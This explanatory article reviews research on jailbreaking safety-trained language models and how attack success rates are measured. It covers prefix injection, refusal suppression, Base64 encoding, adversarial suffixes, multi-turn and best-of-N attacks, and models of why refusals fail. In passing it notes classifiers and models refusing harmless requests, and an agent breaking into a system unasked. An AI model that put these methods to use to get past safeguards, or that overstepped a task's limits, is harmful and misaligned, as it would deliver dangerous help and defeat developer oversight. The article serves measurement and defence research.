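# Jailbreaks of safety-trained language models: success rates in research and the risk of misuse as capability grows

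## Safety training, jailbreaks and how success is counted

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a nerve agent or breaking into a power company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards to obtain help the developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no provider can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. The remaining questions are how often jailbreaks succeed and what an attacker gains when one does. Researchers have published many success rates, but these are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as a success.

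### How a model learns to refuse

The developer first trains the model to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including documents about organic chemistry and software flaws. It has no particular tendency to refuse at this stage. It may follow a question with an answer, more questions or a forum argument, depending on what usually followed such questions in the text.

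The developer next turns this predictor into an assistant, typically in two steps. First, the developer continues the prediction training on example conversations written by people or another model, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Second, the model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters or a rating model pick the best one. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then makes such answers more likely. The preferred answer is a refusal if the request is for a working weapon, and help if it is a chemistry exam question. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones.

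The second half of that definition matters because a model that refused everything would pass any test that counted only refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of test requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, therefore pairs every harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Each model gets one score for the harmful content it produces and another for the harmless requests it refuses.

Safety training of this kind changes which answers are likely, but it does not aim to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, old model, without using a jailbreak. When asked once, the model gave no answer that any of their three judging methods counted as harmful. When asked 100 times, at an ordinary setting for randomness, it gave at least one answer that their strictest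 method counted as harmful for half of the requests. One author's informal reading put the share at about 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that training had made harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, but they call this a hypothesis because some of the additional answers counted as harmful may be garbled text that the judge misclassified.

### The safeguards around the model

Developers use other safeguards alongside safety training. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in the model and in the system around it, and describes the whole field as nascent. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example of how these safeguards work together.

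The layer closest to the model consists of safety classifiers, separate and smaller models that check requests and responses and block those they find dangerous. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules on what to block and allow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, fewer dangerous ones do, but some programmers with innocent problems are also refused. OpenAI is developing a variant that monitors signals inside the model while it generates a response and can interrupt the response.

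Access controls limit who can use a model. Anthropic gave only a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Developers can also review logs afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks that worked.

These layers can fail separately. A prompt may overcome the model's trained refusal but still trigger a classifier, and an attack that gets past both leaves a record that can lead to the attacker losing the account.

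### What the word covers

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft defines them more broadly, as any technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Familiar techniques include role-play, disguised or coded wording, and long runs of harmless-looking questions that gradually lead to a forbidden one. A single-turn attack is made in one message, and a multi-turn attack develops over a conversation.

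People often confuse jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker, with prompt injection. In prompt injection the user is the victim of a third party, who hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The two can overlap, since the hidden text may itself contain a jailbreak.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards altogether by retraining or editing it until it stops refusing, after which no jailbreak prompt is needed. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, this is probably possible for all open-weight models, so releasing one may be irreversible. A developer can fix a jailbreak of a model on its own servers with a new classifier, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

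It isn't a jailbreak either when a model exceeds its instructions without being prompted to, as when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaks into a system that nobody asked it to touch. The failure lies in how the model pursues its task, and a test of resistance to hostile prompts may miss it.

Even with these cases set aside, the definition is imprecise because it depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting, and Anthropic replied that this was no real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are almost inevitable because the safety margin covers some harmless requests. If a classifier blocks harmless bug-fixing as a precaution and a user gets the bug fixed anyway, the user has bypassed a safeguard but gained nothing dangerous.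 Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The company has an obvious interest in describing bypasses of its own product as minor, but such bypasses do differ from those that give users dangerous help, and a simple count would not show the difference.

### Breadth and usefulness

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, but studies differ on what counts as "most". FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Anthropic gives no number and describes a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly". A technique that worked on 70 per cent of harmful biology requests would therefore not be universal by FAR.AI's definition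 but might well be by Anthropic's.

Breadth matters because dangerous projects usually have many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but be refused at the next, and then has to find another jailbreak. But breadth alone doesn't show how dangerous a jailbreak is, because a technique that unlocks everything in a weak model may give the user nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. Anthropic therefore scores breadth and capability gain separately. The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale also rates scope separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that rating runs from one specific action up to unrelated categories of attack.

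A response can also violate a policy without giving usable help with a dangerous task. A model might agree to explain how to make a poison and then offer only generalities about laboratory glassware. It hasn't refused, but its answer doesn't help anyone make the poison. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, was a response to this problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that StrongREJECT's developers argued that a simple yes-or-no count overestimates the success of attacks when a model doesn't refuse but gives little useful harmful information.

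StrongREJECT has a judge (the person, word filter or model that decides whether a response counts as a success) rate each response for specificity, s, and convincingness, c, both from 1 to 5, and record whether it is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. So does a reply that avoids refusing but has the lowest rating on both scales. Convincing is not the same as correct, however, and a fluent recipe that would fail in practice can still score well.

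### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is in its simplest form a fraction:

ASR = harmful requests that obtained an answer judged harmful / harmful requests tried.

The unit is the request. If the researchers allow several attempts, a request usually counts as a success when any one of them works.

Suppose researchers put each of 100 harmful requests to a model once. Forty responses contain a stock refusal phrase. Of the other 60, 25 are beside the point (garbled text or a rewording of the request), 20 stay on the subject but offer only generalities, and 15 give specific and credible instructions. A word filter that searches for refusal phrases counts all 60 as successes, so the ASR is 60 per cent. A judge that requires a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 might rate the generalities 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, giving a score of 0.375, and the instructions 4 for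 each, giving 0.75. It counts only the 15 responses with instructions as successes, so the ASR is 15 per cent.

Suppose the same 100 responses had come from 20 requests, each sent five times. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and the 15 usable answers were spread across nine of the requests.

| Definition of success | 100 requests, one attempt each | 20 requests, five attempts each |
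|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 60% | 100% |
| StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | 15% | 45% |

These numbers are invented, but real gaps can be wider. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into rarely used languages, the ASR was 96.0 per cent when scored by a word filter and 2.7 per cent when scored by a model applying the StrongREJECT criteria.

Interpreting a published figure requires knowing what the requests were. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models had "failed" 31 to 52 per cent of the time without a jailbreak. The set included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. Many of those failures may be models answering questions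 they had no reason to refuse.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the attack. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1 per cent, 90 attempts give about a 60 per cent chance, and 392 attempts give 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method scored 89 per cent and a rival scored 31 per cent. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had one, so the comparison cannot show which is the better attack.

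The judge makes mistakes too, and they distort the ASR most when true successes are rare. If an attack truly succeeds on 2 per cent of requests, with one attempt each, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of true successes but wrongly passes 5 per cent of failures, the expected ASR is 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 98, or 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. A low ASR for a well-defended model may therefore consist largely of the judge's errors.

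Researchers also assume different levels of access for the attacker. Maple and colleagues assume someone who can send a single prompt and see the reply, but who knows nothing of the model's parameters or hidden instructions. Other researchers use the parameters to compute which strings of characters will make the model more likely to comply, which an outsider cannot do directly to a model on a company's servers.

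Finally, a success rate can depend on whether the classifiers were switched on, because a bare model can behave very differently from the product that customers use. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested one set of classifiers against 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the ASR fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

### Researchers and ordinary attackers

Researchers often have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. They may have permission to send thousands of harmful requests without losing their accounts, and sometimes the developer switches off one layer of safeguards so that they can study the one beneath. They can also call on specialists. According to Anthropic, government bodies, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to find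 and fix weaknesses. Such experts can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, which a novice with a jailbreak often cannot.

The attacker has different advantages. He only needs his technique to work for one project, not across a whole benchmark. He can send follow-up messages and keep trying for weeks, while a study may allow only one message or have a fixed budget. He can also take a refused request to a different company's model, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out, so the safeguards that matter to him may be the weakest on the market.

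## Theories of why safety training leaves gaps

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model. Several groups have tried to explain why some prompts still elicit that knowledge, and how quickly a persistent attacker will find one.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of these gaps. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but adds that the reasons particular attacks work remain poorly understood.

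The first cause is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely clash in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that forces a choice between them. In an attack called prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to open its reply with a harmless-looking phrase. The model tends to comply because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. In the text the model first learned from, a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening, so the model tends to go on and answer the request. In a related attack, refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the wording that refusals normally use.

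Wei and colleagues doubt that making models larger will resolve this conflict, because it comes from the training objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which they say GPT-4 was based on, by rewarding preferred answers but also penalising the model for moving too far from the original text predictor. Even safety training therefore balanced safety against keeping the model close to that predictor.

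The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because models first learn from a far wider range of text than safety training includes. Large models, for example, learn to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Safety training probably contains few harmful requests in Base64, so a model can understand such a request without having learned to refuse it. Ciphers, other languages and unusual output formats may leave similar gaps.

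To test the theory, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both released in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic reply as a success, whatever its quality.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
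| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with its rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The neutral and reversed versions are the best evidence for competing objectives. They keep the form of the attack but remove the part that is supposed to make it succeed, and on GPT-4 most or all of the effect disappears. Wei and colleagues then tried their three strongest attacks on 317 further requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. At least one of the three worked on 96 per cent of the requests for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude. Both models are old, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

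Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. Yet other attacks still got it to answer all 32 requests. Training against a known family of attacks had blocked that family, along with some harmless use, but left the model vulnerable to others.

The theory's weakness is that one can describe almost any successful jailbreak afterward as a clash of objectives or an unfamiliar input. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are proprietary. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the more specific hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the model's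 safety training. The combined attack in the table is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't show that the combination was needed, since Base64 alone already worked on both models.

### Why safeguards have to keep up with the model

Greater capability can evidently make a model more vulnerable to some jailbreaks and less vulnerable to others. GPT-4 could read requests encoded in Base64 and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, could not read the encoding, and only 3 per cent of its replies were harmful, while 91 per cent were unclear. Role-play attacks showed the reverse pattern, with one popular prompt succeeding on 97 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent to GPT-4.

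Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Each new ability lets the model act on more inputs, and safety training has to cover those too. The same applies to a safety classifier, because if it cannot decode a message that the main model can, it has no basis for flagging the request or an answer written in the same code.

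This argument does not quite show that the classifier must be as large as the model. A small classifier could block any text it cannot decode, which would stop the encoded request along with some harmless ones. It could also use signals from inside the main model, which has already decoded the request. The argument is strongest against a small filter that lets unfamiliar text through by default.

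### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in a response where safety training has its effect. They took two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each available both with and without safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

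D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P and Q are the two versions' probabilities and the sum runs over possible next tokens x. It is zero when the versions agree and grows as they differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

Safety training seems to have mostly taught the models how to begin their replies. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama model opened 96.1 per cent of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Forcing the version without safety training to begin with a refusal phrase cut its share of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Ordinary text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can score well on safety tests by learning little more than how to start a refusal.

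The usual safety training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example conversations don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then break off. Reinforcement learning rewards only responses the model produces itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be corrected there.

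Safety-trained models are more likely to give harmful answers when something else supplies the opening of the reply. As Qi and colleagues placed more tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the reply, the models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Prefix injection aims for the same result through the prompt. The account may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues got more harmful answers by asking 100 times. Random sampling occasionally produces an opening other than a refusal, and little stops the model after that. Retraining an open-weight model exploits the same weakness. Six update steps on harmful examples raised one model's attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

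This kind of shallow training seems at least partly fixable. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and it became more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from changing the training order. The new order suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models.

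A model that continues a harmful answer may still have information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harmfulness become clearer as the response gets longer, though they appear far more at certain formatting tokens than in the generated text. The shallow account therefore describes how safety training changed the models' output more than what a monitor could detect inside them.

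### An impossibility argument and its assumptions

Deeper training might close the gap that Qi and colleagues found, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that no training is safe against every prompt if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

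P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad source after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the other source moves the model towards the bad source. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad source adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The odds in favour of the bad source then grow by a factor of roughly e^β per sentence. If α, the bad source's initial weight, is one in a million and β is 2, seven sentences bring the odds to about even, since e^14 is about 1.2 million. If training makes the bad source a million times rarer still, the attacker needs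 fourteen sentences, only twice as many.

The formal result uses a score for each sentence's behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Suppose the bad source's expected score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt that brings the expected score of the whole model's next sentence below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

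(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because the model's own refusals resemble the good source and pull the odds back.

The proof applies to a real model only as far as the mixture describes that model. It is much easier to accept that α is above zero than that the bad source stays bad after every prompt and never becomes hard to tell from the good one. Nobody can extract such a source from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues used a Llama model retrained to behave badly as a stand-in, and measured traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Prompts of a few sentences shifted a safety-trained model much as predicted. But the score covers only the next sentence, and a rude remark is very different from several pages of correct laboratory instructions. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge has no source of such instructions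 for a prompt to bring out.

The theorem also covers only a single model with fixed parameters, not the separate classifiers that now surround many products. If a classifier blocks the exchange, the user receives nothing, however far the prompt has shifted the model. The prompts in the proof consist of text typical of the bad source, which may be easy for a classifier to detect. The theorem does not guarantee that any exchange can both shift the model and get past the classifier, as a successful attack on the whole product would require.

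Wolf and colleagues consider a developer who draws n responses and returns the best-behaved one, which adds only (log n)/β sentences to their bound. But such a system always returns a response, whereas a classifier can block every response. This doesn't prove that classifiers are secure, since they also make mistakes.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker without a clever prompt can still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 63 per cent for 100 attempts at p = 1 per cent.

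The average success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate after many, because a model resists some requests more strongly than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success for half the requests and no chance for the other half, which gives an average of 1 per cent. After 100 attempts, each request in the first half has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, so the overall rate is about 43 per cent. After 1,000 attempts, the overall rate is near 50 per cent, whereas it would be close to 100 per cent if every request had a 1 per cent chance per attempt.

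The formula also applies only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation has to come from changes in the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defences. Sending an identical prompt to a model with no randomness produces the same refusal each time. A provider may close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, but someone who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

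Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows when an attacker makes many random alterations to a request. Over 159 harmful requests, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) ≈ a k^(−b),

with a and b constant for each model. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

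This looks inconsistent with the formula for a single request, in which the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both can hold. Take a set of requests in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common. The average chance that k attempts all fail is

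∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share of requests not yet jailbroken is 10 per cent after nine attempts, 1 per cent after 99 and 0.1 per cent after 999. The easy requests drop out early, and those that remain have ever smaller values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, a power law with exponent b requires the density of requests near p = 0 to be proportional to p^(b − 1). They also explained an exception in the earlier data. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose faster than any power law because every request was jailbroken within the available attempts, leaving no harder requests to slow the rise.

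Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assumed that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that produces a power law. They used 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

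### Two rival accounts of the curve

Two papers from 2026 dispute whether the power law is the whole story. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the form of the curve depends on the strength of the attack. In their account the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is approximately

C e^(−μk) k^(−ν),

where C, μ and ν are constants. The important one is μ. The quantity e^(−μ) is the highest probability of a safe answer that any request approaches. With no attack or a weak one, the model refuses some requests almost perfectly, so μ is zero and the power law remains. A strong attack gives even the most resistant request a real chance of success on each attempt. Then μ is above zero and the exponential term takes over.

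For Llama-3.2-3B under a strong automated attack, the highest probability that a single attempt at a request would fail was about 0.9. Even for such a request, the chance that 50 attempts would all fail is only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers derived the two regimes from the physics of disordered magnets, treating the attack as an external magnetic field, and found broadly matching trends in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law even under attack. The researchers did not test additional defences such as classifiers.

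Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed power law even for simple random alterations. This "trap model", borrowed from the physics of glass, represents refusal as a barrier. In simplified notation, the chance that one altered request obtains a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − h/T), capped at 1.

A is a barrier specific to each request, h is an additional barrier that varies randomly with each alteration, and T is the model's randomness setting. Biroli assumes that A follows a bell curve across requests, so after averaging over alterations, the logarithm of p approximately follows one too. This distribution contains too few extremely resistant requests to sustain a power law, so the exponent should rise as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

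Biroli also compared forecasts by fitting curves to 100 alterations and extending them to 10,000. In predicting the share of requests still unbroken, the trap model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on another. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will make a model look more resistant to a long attack than it is. Hughes and colleagues' results hint at this. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates, and they noticed a slight bend in the curve for GPT-4o.

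Biroli also disagrees with Halder and colleagues about the exponential part. Biroli thinks it may be a side effect of small test sets. With 400 requests, eventually only the hardest one matters, and the failure rate of any single request falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the exponential drop came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But the trap model does not describe attacks that optimise their wording step by step, which Halder and colleagues used, so both accounts could be right about the attacks they cover.

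The evidence for the trap model is also narrow. Biroli tested it only on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and ran the comparison at 10,000 alterations on two of them. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outsider cannot do to a model on a company's servers. A human audit rejected most of the main judge's "harmful" labels, although the curve kept its shape under a stricter judge.

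### Predictions that experiments could check

Mismatched generalisation predicts that when a new model can read a form of text that its predecessor could not, its refusals will be weaker in that form until the developer extends safety training to it. Wei and colleagues gave the example of a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not read reliably but a successor might. Researchers can test the prediction by putting the same harmful requests to a model in plain and disguised form, using harmless requests to check that it understands the disguise. Equal refusal rates would count against the theory. More capable models could still be safer overall if better general training outweighs the new gaps.

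Qi and colleagues' account predicts that deeper training will help most against attacks that control how a reply begins. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports such an improvement. Deeper training should help less against disguised requests if the model never recognises them as harmful while answering. A study that ran both kinds of attack before and after deeper training could separate the two explanations. The effect of competing objectives is harder to isolate, because researchers would have to vary the penalty for moving away from the original predictor while keeping the rest of the training fixed. That requires the kind of open replication that Wei and colleagues called for.

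Wolf and colleagues claim that a suitable prompt exists, and a failed search for one cannot refute this. But researchers can check whether the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α as training makes the bad behaviour rarer.

The explanations of scaling disagree most sharply. Researchers could test them by using the same attack on a larger set of requests. If the switch to exponential growth then came at a larger number of attempts, that would support Biroli's explanation. If it came at the same number, the strength of the attack would be the more likely cause. Biroli could not run such tests on frontier models because of the computing cost and the providers' terms of service. The developers could run each test twice, first with the classifiers off and then with them on.

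## Automated attack experiments and what their success rates mean

A person can write a jailbreak by hand, but a program can also search for one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program and open-weight models to search for a suffix, a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. A single suffix worked on many different requests, and also on closed models that were not used in the search.

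To measure this transfer, Zou and colleagues collected 388 harmful requests and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2. They reported "non-trivial" success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found Claude 2 more robust than the other commercial models. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, puts the method's success rate at 30 to 50 per cent. Transfer mattered because an attacker with the string needed no skill at persuasion, and because developers could no longer protect a model just by keeping its parameters secret.

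Those rates are a poor guide to current models. The models tested are long out of date, and the rates may be too high because a word filter was used to count successes. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran a suffix attack on three small open-weight models. It succeeded on 66 per cent of requests when judged by a word filter, but on only 27 per cent when judged by a model using the StrongREJECT criteria.

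In most newer experiments, one language model writes readable prompts to jailbreak another. The attacking model needs the target's replies but not its parameters, and it can use each refusal to write a better prompt.

### Attacks that develop over a conversation

TEMPEST, the attack that Young replicated, holds several conversations with the target model at once, drops those that make no progress and continues the rest. Its inventors had reported success on 97 to 100 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama model. In December 2025 Young ran it on ten newer models from eight companies, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the paper's abstract are these 100 requests, each put to ten models. A request counted as a success only if the judge scored at least one reply 10 out of 10 for harm.

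Attacks succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of requests to six models: Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Large 3, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Cogito 2.1. The rate was lower for the other four: 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 73 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B, 55 per cent for MiniMax M2 and 42 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it replies. Young found no relation between a model's size and the success rate of attacks on it, though ten models are too few to rule one out.

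There is some reason to doubt the judge's scores, because the model that gave them, DeepSeek V3.1, also wrote the attacks and was one of the ten targets. Young had a second model, Llama Guard 3, score a random sample of 500 conversations, and the two agreed on 78.8 per cent of them. DeepSeek marked 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard marked as safe, and the reverse happened in 32, so using Llama Guard instead would have lowered the rate in this sample by about 8 percentage points. Even that reduction may be too small. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared a Llama Guard judge with human readers and found that the judge marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

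Judge errors matter much more for some of these models than for others. Mistral Large 3 needed only 115 replies for all 100 requests to succeed, so nearly every request worked on the first try and the judge had few chances to make a mistake. GPT-OSS 20B produced 8,038 replies, about 80 per request. If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmless replies, independently each time, a request that draws 80 harmless replies has a 55 per cent chance of being counted as a success. Such errors could account for much of GPT-OSS 20B's 78 per cent success rate, in which case the real gap between the weak models and the stronger ones is wider than the published one.

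Young did not test any Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, without the filters that products may add. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and about 466 multi-turn attacks. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and stands to gain from the claim in the report's subtitle that frontier models "collapse". The table covers seven of the 15 models.

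| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-turn success rate does not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. The table supports this, but it is less clear that the extra turns explain the difference between the two rates. Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks far better than single-turn ones. On the same request, an attacker with a conversation should do at least as well as one with a single message, because the conversation can start with that message. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns.

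The single-turn and multi-turn tests seem to differ in several ways. The categories with the highest success rates include hate speech, profanity and specialised advice in the single-turn test, and murder and attempts to extract hidden instructions in the multi-turn test. The multi-turn rate also counts each attack separately. An average conversation contains nearly five attacks, so a conversation that succeeds on the fifth may contribute four failures. The Cisco team chose some of its prompts because they had a high success rate, and Conley and Chang used Cisco's existing success labels without judging the replies again. They warn readers not to treat the rates as an absolute measure of harm.

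Comparing two settings of one model avoids most of these difficulties. Switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. Young found a similar drop, from 97 per cent for Kimi K2 to 42 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, and suggests that reasoning first can help a model detect a manipulative framing before it answers. The Kimi comparison isolates the effect of reasoning slightly less well, because it involves two separate models whose training may differ. Neither study used attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Young cites earlier work in which such an attack cut a model's refusal rate from 98 per cent to below 2 per cent.

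### Rewording a single message

An attack can succeed in a single message if the request is written in an unfamiliar style. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from an established test set and had a model rewrite each one as an exercise in literary, theological or philosophical interpretation while keeping its underlying aim. They sent the original and rewritten versions to 31 models, each as a single message.

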